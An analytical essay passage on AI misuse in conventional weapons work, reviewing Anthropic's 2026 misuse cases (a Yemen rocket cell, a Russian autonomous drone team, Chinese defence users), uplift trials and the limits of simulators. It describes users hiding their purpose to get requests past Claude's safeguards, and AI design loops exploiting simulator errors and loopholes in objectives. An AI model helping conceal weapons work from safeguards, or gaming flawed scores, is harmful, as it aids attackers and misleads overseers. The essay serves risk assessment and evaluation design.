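People have used AI in weapons work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes abuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. In the other two, they used it to buy goods for defence customers or to collect intelligence on foreign weapons.

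| Case | Who the users appeared to be | Help they wanted | Part played by simulation | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, guided weapons | An unnamed cell in the north of the country | Guidance software | Simulated flights | One test firing, which appears to have failed |
| Russia, drone swarm | Probably a small freelance team with university ties | Software for drones that attack without human approval | Tests of the software | Code loaded onto real electronics; no flight described |
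| China, torpedo defence | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | A specification, a long proposal and some software | None described | Documents drafted; approval unknown |
| China, air-defence suppression | A defence researcher linked to military institutes | Software for planning attacks | The software was itself a simulation | 12 versions built; use unknown |
| Russia, procurement | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers and drafting purchase documents | None described | At least one order described as shipped |
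| China, intelligence | A defence intelligence writer with a team of three | Research on foreign directed-energy weapons | None described | Briefings drafted for senior leaders |

Anthropic inferred most of these identities from account data and from what the users wrote. It could not tie the torpedo work to a specific organisation or verify the drone team's claim that Russian state bodies had funded it. The outcomes are even less certain, because users who get what they need from a chatbot have no reason to return and report the results.

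Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these users and has since introduced new automated filters for weapons work.

### The Yemen cell

The cell had three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do the work of human software engineers, running several copies at once and giving each a job. They hid the purpose of their work, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

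The cell test-fired a guided rocket at some point. The test seems to have failed, because within hours its members went back to Claude for help working out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

The cause of the failure is not public. It could have been the guidance software, the rocket itself or a problem at launch, so the failure is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's code. So is the launch, since a rocket can leave the ground with bad guidance software. The three programmes may also have been at very different stages. The only test firing Anthropic reports is of the guided rocket, and the long-range missile and the glide vehicle may have been little more than ambitions.

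The cell's return to Claude matters more for this subject than the failure does, because the group had a real flight to learn from, which outsiders in a secretive field usually lack. In the stent study, the model learned only from simulator results. People who have their own rocket and somewhere to fire it can use the results to correct their simulator as well as their design. It is not known whether this cell did so.

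Anthropic did not say who the users were. As Sarah El Deeb of the Associated Press pointed out in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (2026), the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen, which suggests that they were behind the work. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the movement's political bureau, told the agency that it was "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources to develop military capabilities, and that they had their own modern production technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his answer doesn't rule out that some of the movement's engineers used Claude for part of the work.

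If the cell did belong to the Houthis, it had a large weapons effort behind it. According to XCEPT, a conflict research programme, the movement has fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 km away and now makes many of its systems inside Yemen. It still depends on other countries for parts, which better software would not change. An analysis from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, describes imported components as necessary at every level of domestic assembly.

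### What part did simulation play?

Anthropic describes simulation in three of the six cases. In two of them, the Yemen cell and the Russian drone team, people wrote software with Claude's help and tested it in simulated flight. That is a simulation feedback loop in the broad sense. But Anthropic gives no scores, number of rounds or comparison between early and late versions, so readers can't tell how much the simulator contributed. It is also unclear how automatic the process was. Claude Code can run a program, read the results and revise its own work, but a person may have directed each step.

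The drone team had at least started moving from simulation to hardware by loading some of its code onto real electronics. The team intended the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and to attack without a human decision.

In the air-defence case, the user was building the simulation itself, as planning software that modelled an opponent's defences and worked out which to suppress first. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Software like this helps plan the use of existing weapons rather than design new ones. Its value depends on how accurate its data on the opponent's equipment are. Anthropic cautions that how often the user mentioned a system shows the user's interest in it, not what the software could do.

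The torpedo case had a feedback loop but no simulator. The user had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages, criticise it in the role of a hostile expert and then revise it, over many rounds. This probably made the proposal more persuasive, but a persuasive proposal can still describe a weapon that doesn't work. Claude is likely to miss some of the same problems when reviewing a design as when writing it, whereas a simulator's errors are at least separate from those of the model that made the design.

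In its account of the six cases, Anthropic doesn't mention anyone retraining a language model on a simulator's scores, the method that gave Simonds the strongest rocket results. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about that part of the warning, but they are better evidence about prompted models. None of these users had Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and they still found the weaker ones useful enough to keep using.

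Two of the groups also had tools that Anthropic cannot switch off. The Yemen cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and does not need Claude, and the air-defence researcher was running another language model on an internal network. The cell's toolkit can test a design but cannot produce the next one. An open-weight model might be able to do that, though probably not as well as Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests published alongside the misuse cases, found that open-weight models trailed the best Claude models but still showed a level of ability that the company considers worrying.

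### How reliable is the account?

Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have traditionally uncovered secret weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public records. They see what a group built but have to guess how. Anthropic, by contrast, could read the requests but could not see what was being built, and it acknowledges that its view of the Yemen programme as a whole was limited. It inferred even the failed test from the questions that followed.

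Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic has not published the conversations. It had good reason not to, since they might help another group, but readers therefore have to trust the company's judgement about what the code was for and how good it was.

Anthropic has incentives both for and against publishing a report like this. The report shows that the company catches abuse, and it supports the company's long-standing argument that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. But it is embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that people used its product to work on missiles and that its safeguards let some of the requests through. It is reassuring that Anthropic stressed that the users were already skilled and that it had no evidence of a fielded weapon, since a company that only wanted to frighten people would probably not have done so.

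Anthropic's wording is less careful in the tests published on the same day, where it writes that it has found real actors "successfully using models for this kind of work". That can be true only if success means producing usable software. The one weapon test in the six cases apparently failed, and Anthropic notes in the same publication that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint.

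The reaction has been thoughtful but has added little technical evidence. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's work on biological policy, welcomes the cases as real evidence in a debate that often relies on hypotheticals, and warns against both dismissing them and overreacting. His advice is sensible, but he was writing mainly about biology and relying on Anthropic's description. A missile engineer who had examined the Yemen cell's code could say much more about how far the work had got.

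Records from a second company would also help, because each developer sees only what happens on its own platform. The air-defence researcher's use of another model shows how much can happen elsewhere.

### Novices, or specialists working faster?

The most important finding for this question is that, according to Anthropic, the users in all four weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware they were writing software for and expertise in it. None of the cases shows a beginner developing a weapon with a chatbot.

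Anthropic's five biological cases are similar in that the people involved were working scientists and the company does not claim they intended harm.

Akash Shah draws a more alarming conclusion from the same facts in *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Shah argues that the Yemen cell used Claude to get around a shortage of trained software engineers. According to Shah, nobody had previously documented in public a non-state group using a commercial AI tool in place of engineers on this scale. Shah also sees the start of a pattern, because the Russian drone team, an unrelated group, did something similar.

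The two readings are more compatible than they look, because someone can know a great deal about rockets without being able to write the software that steers them. Anthropic's statement that the cell used Claude "in place of human software engineers" fits a group that had rocket specialists but too few programmers, and it also fits one that had programmers and wanted to save their time. Shah assumes a shortage, which is plausible for a small cell in a country at war, but Anthropic does not say how many engineers the cell had or what they could do without help.

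The security writer Bruce Schneier holds a view closer to Shah's. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, Schneier (2026) expects more such cases because AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". Clive Robinson, a reader, commented on the post that some of what Claude did for the cell was at the level of a second-year undergraduate group project, and that student rocket clubs do similar things with free software. If Robinson is right, Claude gave the cell less than the headlines suggest, since its help should be compared with what the members could have downloaded anyway. But a student project that sometimes works is far from a reliable weapon, and Robinson's comparison fits the simplest of the three programmes much better than the long-range missile.

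Nobody can settle this from the published facts, because Anthropic saw what the cell did with Claude but not what it could have done without it. In the report's section on cyberattacks, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. By that measure, the Yemen cell's known uplift is zero because its work caused no known harm, though the cell may still have saved months of programming.

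In computer crime, by contrast, Anthropic has reported people using Claude to do things beyond their own skills. An earlier threat report (Anthropic, 2025) described someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and who apparently could not have written its core parts without Claude. The September 2026 cases include two undergraduates in China who attacked about fifty organisations, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). These crimes required only working software, but a missile programme also needs a missile, and the people who have one tend to be specialists already.

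This explanation fits the barriers set out at the start, but the safeguards and the choice of cases could also explain why no novices appear. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical ones. A programme with a rocket to fire meets that standard, but a teenager who asks for help with a missile and gives up after three refusals would probably never appear in such a report. Anthropic also observes, in discussing biology, that openly stated bad intentions are often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Filters catch these users most easily. Many beginners could therefore have tried without appearing in the published record, so their absence from six selected cases is only weak evidence that they are not getting far with weapons.

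The specialists' involvement is also not reassuring, because help with design adds most to the chance of success for people who have already solved the problems that software can't solve for them. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a sound design from 10% to 80% raised a group's overall chance only from 0.1% to 0.8%, because it would probably fail to build the device. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that another group already makes and fires rockets and has a 50% chance of building whatever it designs. The same help raises its overall chance from 5% to 40%. Both groups become eight times more likely to succeed, but the second gains 35 percentage points and the first less than one. The Yemen cell had solved at least enough of the practical problems to launch a rocket.

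## How is the added danger measured?

Anthropic's misuse cases do not establish how much Claude helped. Measuring that takes an experiment, and researchers have tried three kinds. They have tested models working alone in simulators, compared people with and without AI on computer tasks, and made the same comparison in physical work. Tests of a model alone are quick and easy to repeat, but they cannot show how much AI helps people because no people take part. Physical trials come closest to the real danger, but they are slow and expensive, and very few have been done.

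### A model alone in a simulator

In September 2026, alongside its report on misuse, Anthropic published three evaluations in which models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone. In the main one, the software had to steer the drone into a target. Each model worked alone from a written brief and refined its design, the software, through a simulation feedback loop. It tried the software in the simulator, received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, revised the code and launched again, for twelve launches in all.

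For each model, the researchers ran five of these trials at each of nine difficulty levels, a total of 540 launches. They varied the details of every launch so that a model could not memorise one scenario, and gave all the models the same variations.

| Model | Share of 540 launches that hit the target |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1.6% |
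| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% |

Opus 5's score of 20% is an average over easy and hard levels, and it counts every launch, including those the model used to find its mistakes. It therefore doesn't measure how often the finished software hits. A model that needs eight of its twelve launches to get the software working can score at most 33%.

At the bottom of the table, the scores of 1.6% and 0.7% represent about nine hits and four hits, too few to reliably distinguish Kimi K3 from Sonnet 5. Opus 5's lead is more reliable, but a little surprising, because both Mythos models were far better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken in another test in the same publication. A model's rank in one field evidently doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

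Anthropic describes the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked without internet access, a library of finished solutions to build on, or anyone studying the flight data with them. A motivated person would have all three. The researchers also read the models' working and concluded that the weaker models were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner could help fix.

That argument is convincing if the partner knows something about flight software, but less so for a beginner, who may not recognise the mistakes and could even talk the model out of a good idea. The floor also applies only inside the simulator, which is simpler than the real world in some respects. The researchers write that nothing replaces hardware testing when a system has to work on a battlefield.

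They also say that they "do not measure uplift directly". Measuring it would have required people to attempt the tasks both with and without AI, and nobody attempted them either way. We therefore don't know whether 20% is better or worse than a student could manage with free flight software in the same number of launches, a question that Clive Robinson's comment about student rocket clubs raises.

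The evaluations work well for tracking change. Researchers can give the same test to each new model at little cost, and this test can still measure improvement because no model consistently solved the hardest levels. Kimi K3's low score is only temporary reassurance, because the model did better on one of the other drone tasks and the stent researchers were already using its successor by November.

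### People with and without AI at a computer

Researchers need human participants to measure uplift. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI. The groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute any large difference between them to the AI.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and those with AI could consult several leading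 models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and they did better with it on seven of the eight sets. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts without it. The effects are large, but the results for six of the eight sets come from the same ten people, whom the researchers switched between conditions in a fixed order instead of at random.

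The novices' accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe the overall effect as "4.16 times more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

The same confusion can mislead much more when success is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had people without relevant expertise write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". How much more likely success becomes depends on how many people succeed without AI, which the odds ratio alone doesn't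 show. If 5% succeed without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that to about 20%, or four times as many. If 50% succeed without AI, it raises that to about 82%, which is less than twice as many.

#### When the model does better without the novice

On most of the biology problems, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models. In a test of molecular biology, these novices scored 25% and the best model scored 49%. In a test of practical laboratory research, the novices scored 42% and the best model scored 61%.

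The models often gave the novices a better answer than the one they submitted. Most novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices beat the best model on one very hard general exam, by 28% to 21%. The researchers take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model can produce better results than the model alone, but a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, which may explain part of the difference.

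This finding suggests that a model's score on its own may not be a floor, because adding a beginner can lower it. A trial with inexperienced users may also underestimate what the same people could do later. Someone who learned to copy the best model's answers would have scored about twice as high on the molecular biology test without learning any biology. Copying works less well when the model is wrong, as when Qwen 3.5 simulated a bar with no force on it and reported success. A novice needs to know when to defer to the model, and practice with AI may teach that faster than practice with biology.

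One exception was a long virology design task, on which people without AI scored slightly higher than people with it (58% against 53%). This may be because the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that documents the main method, so no one needed AI to find it. The task doesn't test that explanation cleanly, because part of the participants' instructions was missing by mistake and some models refused to help. Still, the resources a control group receives can determine whether a trial finds uplift.

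#### From good answers to complete plans

A model can give expert-level help without giving much uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts who wrote plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fields. Most of the researchers worked or had worked for Amazon. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

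Before the study, the team defined "material" uplift as a gain that was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological field met this test. Yet the specialists judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 68% of the radiological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. Measuring only the quality of the model's help would have made the two fields seem equally worrying.

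In response to the study, Amazon added training and filtering aimed at the problem, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when the team repeated the test. Amazon was testing its own model, but it did publish the unfavourable first result.

In the revision half of the study, people wrote a plan without AI on the first day and improved it with AI on the second, but nobody spent a second day improving a plan without AI. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second attempt itself. The team's rule that both comparisons must show a gain partly guards against this. The problem would be much more serious in a test of simulation loops, where almost any method improves with more rounds, so we could learn very little about the AI's effect by comparing early and late designs.

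The specialists were also scoring written plans that nobody carried out, so their estimates of what would work are informed guesses. Computer security is one of the few dangerous fields where researchers can safely let people attempt the whole job. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this with 157 participants and three complete simulated attacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. AI made little statistically significant difference to whether people finished. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. On the harder attacks, nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

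The novices' biggest gains came in the opening steps, so AI seems to have helped them more with starting the work than with completing it. However, half the people using it also met refusals, which slowed them down.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because every step of the security trial took place on a computer and the overall gain was still small. The number of steps probably matters too. Someone who has a 60% chance of completing each of six steps has less than a 5% chance of completing them all. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 12%. A trial needs many participants to detect a gain of that size.

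### People with and without AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the most recent large laboratory trial with public results. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked individually on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Participants received safety training and a lesson in using AI, but no laboratory instructions. The models ran without misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for prohibited content.

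Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may still have helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference just missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks and estimated a gain of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold gain, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so it is weak evidence against a doubling.

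Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. That fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video can show how someone holds and moves the equipment. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices were unlikely to notice.

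These results come from models that are now well over a year old. One of the people who ran the trial described its lessons in an article published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers released four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so researchers cannot repeat it for every release. The article proposes large trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests in between. It also warns that trials may understate what AI can do, because participants are still learning to use it. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture to help the model identify what had gone wrong.

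Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare, and Hong and colleagues describe them as small, short or both. For example, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the success rates are not those of people working alone.

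AISI went further, reporting that its internal studies show novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model (quoted in Transformer). That may well be right, particularly with newer models, but success with a model does not by itself show uplift, because one of the novices at Los Alamos also succeeded without AI.

Uplift, even when measured precisely, is different from added danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the 153-person trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood probably rises less than novices' success partly because novices are only some of the people who could cause an outbreak. Trained scientists can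 have accidents, and a skilled attacker may not need AI's help.

### What a sound test of a simulation loop needs

Nobody seems to have run a trial like these on a simulation feedback loop. The civilian design studies included no beginners, the drone evaluations had no human participants, and the biology trials did not test simulators. A good test would borrow from all three and add some comparisons that they lack.

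The most important is a group that has the same simulator and no AI. Without it, researchers would give the language model credit for everything the simulator contributes. A further group should have the simulator and an ordinary optimiser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask novices to design a part that meets a demanding target:

| What the group has | Share that meets the target |
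|---|---|
| Internet only | 4% |
| Internet and simulator | 20% |
| Internet, simulator and ordinary optimiser | 40% |
| Internet, simulator and language model | 48% |

A study that included only the first and last groups would report a twelvefold increase, but most of it would come from tools that have existed for decades. The language model would add 8 percentage points over the optimiser. In a real study, most of the increase could just as easily come from the language model. In the stent study, the language model did far better than the commercial optimiser did at its standard settings, which a novice would probably use.

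People who run uplift studies see the same problem elsewhere. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 of them. One pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on which older tools the control group may use. The interviewees recommended stating which tool or way of working the AI replaces.

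Every group with a simulator also needs the same number of simulations and the same working time. Otherwise the trial would repeat the problem with Simonds's rocket experiment, where the human had ten attempts and the model about 3,000. Researchers could easily add runs in which the language model works alone. If the model alone beat the novices, as it often did in biology, the trial would show how much more the novices could gain by using it better.

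#### Who takes part, and where they start

Engineers can't stand in for beginners, because they would still recognize an impossible result. Gupta and colleagues set an upper limit on participants' relevant education in each of four fields, and a lower limit in three of them. A loop trial could set similar limits on engineering courses and experience with simulation software. It should also record how much practice participants have with AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected complete newcomers to AI to gain little from it at first, and possibly much more six months later.

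Trials can't recruit real attackers. Paid students working to a deadline differ from someone who has a grievance and a year to spare, and researchers can only acknowledge this when they report the results. They can, however, choose participants with relevant skills. All the weapons developers in Anthropic's misuse cases already knew their field, so a trial that included only novices would miss the kind of people who seem to be using AI for this work now. The METR article argues for starting on expert trials soon, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

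Participants should also start at different points. Some should receive a finished loop, with the simulation and objective already in place. Others should receive only a plain description of the goal and set up everything themselves, with or without AI. The earlier evidence suggests that the first group would do well and the second would struggle. The difference between their results would show how much of the expertise still comes from whoever builds the loop.

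#### What they design, and how to score it

The task has to be harmless but difficult in the right way. Romero-Severson and colleagues list what to look for:

- It should be safe even when a participant makes a mistake.
- Few people should be able to complete it without AI.
- It should resemble the work in the threat that concerns the researchers.
- People who fail one part should still be able to try the next.
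- The outcome should not depend on an observer's opinion.

The second condition is easy to overdo. The Los Alamos team found its task too easy to reveal much uplift, while the large biology trial and the harder security tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in any group finished. Researchers need a pilot study to find a difficulty between these extremes.

Designing an ordinary part, such as a light bracket or a quiet fan, would be a suitable task for testing a simulation loop. It would require people to use general skills such as choosing an objective, setting up a simulation and noticing a wrong answer. The results would be less informative about a secret field, but researchers could partly imitate one by inventing an unfamiliar material or an unusual set of rules, so that neither the participants nor the models could rely on published designs.

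The score must include tests that participants haven't used to improve their designs. A loop can exploit loopholes in a score, as the neutron-guide researchers discovered, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. Anthropic handled this well in one of its other drone evaluations by giving models twelve flights to develop their software and then scoring it on five new ones. Researchers running a loop trial could likewise hold back some loads or operating conditions for scoring, check the designs in a second simulator, and build a random sample of them.

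The number of people in a trial matters as much as the task. Researchers need about 200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase in success from 10% to 20% by the usual statistical standard. The laboratory trial had about 77. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, which would raise the number needed to about 330. Simulators can grade every design instead of recording only success or failure, and graded scores usually let researchers detect a difference with fewer people.

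The AI model also has to stay the same throughout the trial. One team told Paskov and colleagues that the model it planned to test began refusing more requests after an update, and that the old version was no longer available. Keeping the control group from using AI is just as necessary and increasingly difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the participants' laptops and on the network, but four of the 76 people in their control group still reported using it occasionally. Researchers can turn the model's safeguards off to measure what it could contribute, or leave them on to measure what an ordinary user would get from it, at least until someone finds a way around the safeguards.

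#### What to publish

Researchers should write down their main comparison, and the size of gain that would worry them, before they see any results. Developers link safeguards to findings like these, and a threshold chosen afterwards could easily be set to suit the results. Collecting predictions in advance also helps. The laboratory result was informative partly because most experts who made forecasts had expected AI to help more.

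UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and Zhang and colleagues published combined results without operational detail. Both decisions are reasonable, but they make the work hard for outsiders to judge. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a full plan. Three of the 16 studies discussed in those interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

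Publishing a working simulation loop is itself a source of uplift. This hardly matters when the loop designs a fan or a bracket, and researchers could release nearly everything. For a task closer to weapons, they could still publish who took part, what each group had access to, how long people worked, how many simulations they ran and how the scores were spread, but withhold the designs, code and simulator set-up. An independent reviewer who is allowed to see the withheld material could then confirm that it supports the published figures. *Principles and Guidelines* treats this kind of outside verification as a separate step above disclosing what the researchers did. The team should also agree in advance which details it will withhold and why, so that a developer cannot later invent a security reason to hide an embarrassing result.

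## What can a simulator not supply?

Even if a trial found large uplift in design work done on a computer, it wouldn't show whether the designs work or whether anyone could build them. The main reason for thinking the risk is limited is that a design can score well in a simulator without leading to a working device. Simulators are wrong in places, outsiders often can't check them, building things takes skills that people can't get from downloaded information, and some materials and equipment remain scarce. These arguments are strong for some technologies and weak for others.

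### Optimisers find a simulator's mistakes

Every simulator leaves out some physics to save time and approximates the rest, and most also have bugs. An engineer who simulates a few sensible designs will usually avoid the worst errors, but an optimiser tends to run into them because it keeps whatever scores well, including designs that score well only because of those errors.

Suppose a design's simulated score is s = f + e, where f is its true performance and e is the simulator's error. Choosing the highest s favours designs with a high f, but also designs with a high e. If f and e vary independently among the candidates, both follow bell curves and the errors average zero, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

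σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_e²)

where σ_f and σ_e are the standard deviations of f and e. If the errors vary half as much as true performance, 80% of the lead is real. If they vary just as much, half of it is. Trying more designs increases the lead but not the share, so the winner's error grows too. A loop that learns can do worse than this formula suggests, because it can head straight for the designs that the simulator gets most wrong.

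In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) give a harmless example. Flat solar panels catch little light in the early morning and late afternoon, so the researchers had a language model write and rewrite programs that arranged panels in three dimensions. A simulator traced the sunlight over one summer day in Boston and scored each arrangement.

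The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but they had panels hanging in mid-air so that light could pass underneath. The researchers added a rule that every panel must connect to the ground, and the search then produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The gaps were too small for the simulator to register properly, so it let light pass through solid panels and counted the same light several times. After the researchers fixed this error, the best design collected about 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, and 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area that people had designed in 2012.

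Here the objective (more energy) was fine but the simulated world was wrong, whereas the loopholes in the neutron-guide and stent studies came from badly written objectives. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one account, software agents playing hide-and-seek learned to surf across the floor on boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Other agents removed ramps from the game by shoving them through a wall.

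Simulators that are neural networks have the same weakness. In another account, researchers trained a network to imitate a video game and then trained a player inside the imitation. The player learned to move in a way that made the monsters' fireballs go out, which doesn't work in the real game.

People can find and fix errors like these, and AI can do much of the work. In the solar study, Google's coding agent identified the floating panels and proposed the rule against them, although a human expert directed the search and helped examine the results. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a less visible failure, in which a simulation becomes unstable partway through but still finishes without an error message. Its system watches each simulation as it runs and can stop it. On control-system problems, a small open-weight model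 scored 42.9 with this system and 28.9 when it wrote code and saw only the finished result. The system also plans and revises the work, so monitoring may not explain the whole gain.

These remedies work better on bugs than on missing physics. A floating panel is easy to see. But if the simulator for the shelf bracket models only a steady load, the loop will thin the metal until the bracket barely carries that load. The real bracket may then crack after a few years of loading and unloading, though nothing in the file or the score would look wrong. A language model would probably flag metal fatigue, because engineering textbooks cover it at length, but in a field with few public records it may miss what the simulator leaves out.

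### Checking a simulator takes real tests

Measurement is the usual way to correct for missing physics. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) describes a simple version, which adjusts the simulator's settings until its predictions more closely match recordings of real behaviour. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) focuses the corrections on errors that an optimiser would exploit. It sets up a game in which one side is rewarded for finding behaviour that the simulator predicts badly, and the other uses new data from those cases to correct the simulator. On standard control problems, this made the simulator more accurate where accuracy mattered most.

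Both methods need real data. The main alternative is to make a design robust enough to work even if the simulator is somewhat wrong. Engineers have long used safety margins for this, but a margin reduces performance, and they need a rough idea of how large the error is to choose one.

Checking a simulator against real trials also shows its accuracy only for conditions similar to the ones tested. Both measured Carnegie Mellon flights fell short of the predicted height, even though model rocketry has plenty of public data. Where governments keep trial results secret, an outsider can't tell whether a simulator's error is 5% or 50%. For some designs, nobody has ever run the trial, so even a well-funded laboratory has to extrapolate.

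Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, expected writing simulation code to become one of the main ways language models could help weapons programmes. This looks sound, given what models can now do with simulators. But a model that writes a simulator has not checked it against anything, and a user who could not have written the code is unlikely to know where it fails.

A group that can run its own trials needs less data from others, and AI may help it learn more from each failure. Stewart described users uploading log files, pictures or video so a model could diagnose what went wrong. Models could read the logs in early 2024, and Stewart expected them to handle images soon. By 2025, participants in the large laboratory trial could use pictures to get a diagnosis. The Yemen cell asked Claude to help diagnose a test firing that appears to have failed.

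How much a diagnosis helps depends on what the group measured and how many failures it can tolerate. Someone with a cheap device can fly it, break it and try again the same afternoon. A diagnosis helps much less when each trial uses up scarce material or attracts attention, because the group has few results to diagnose.

Real tests can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm wired up a physical circuit meant to produce a steady signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and picking up signals from computers in the laboratory. It presumably would have failed in a room without them. A group needs to test a design in varied conditions before relying on it, which again favours those who can test cheaply and often.

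### Skills that documents do not carry

The best-known argument about tacit knowledge and weapons is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They argue that if designers stopped work and died without training successors, the world would, in an important but qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. The textbooks would survive, but anyone starting again would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

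Some of the evidence is historical. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how a spy gave Soviet designers a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and made the project a top priority, but it took four years to produce a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy the American design, which several of its own scientists had worked on. That took longer than the original project too, and the result was significantly different.

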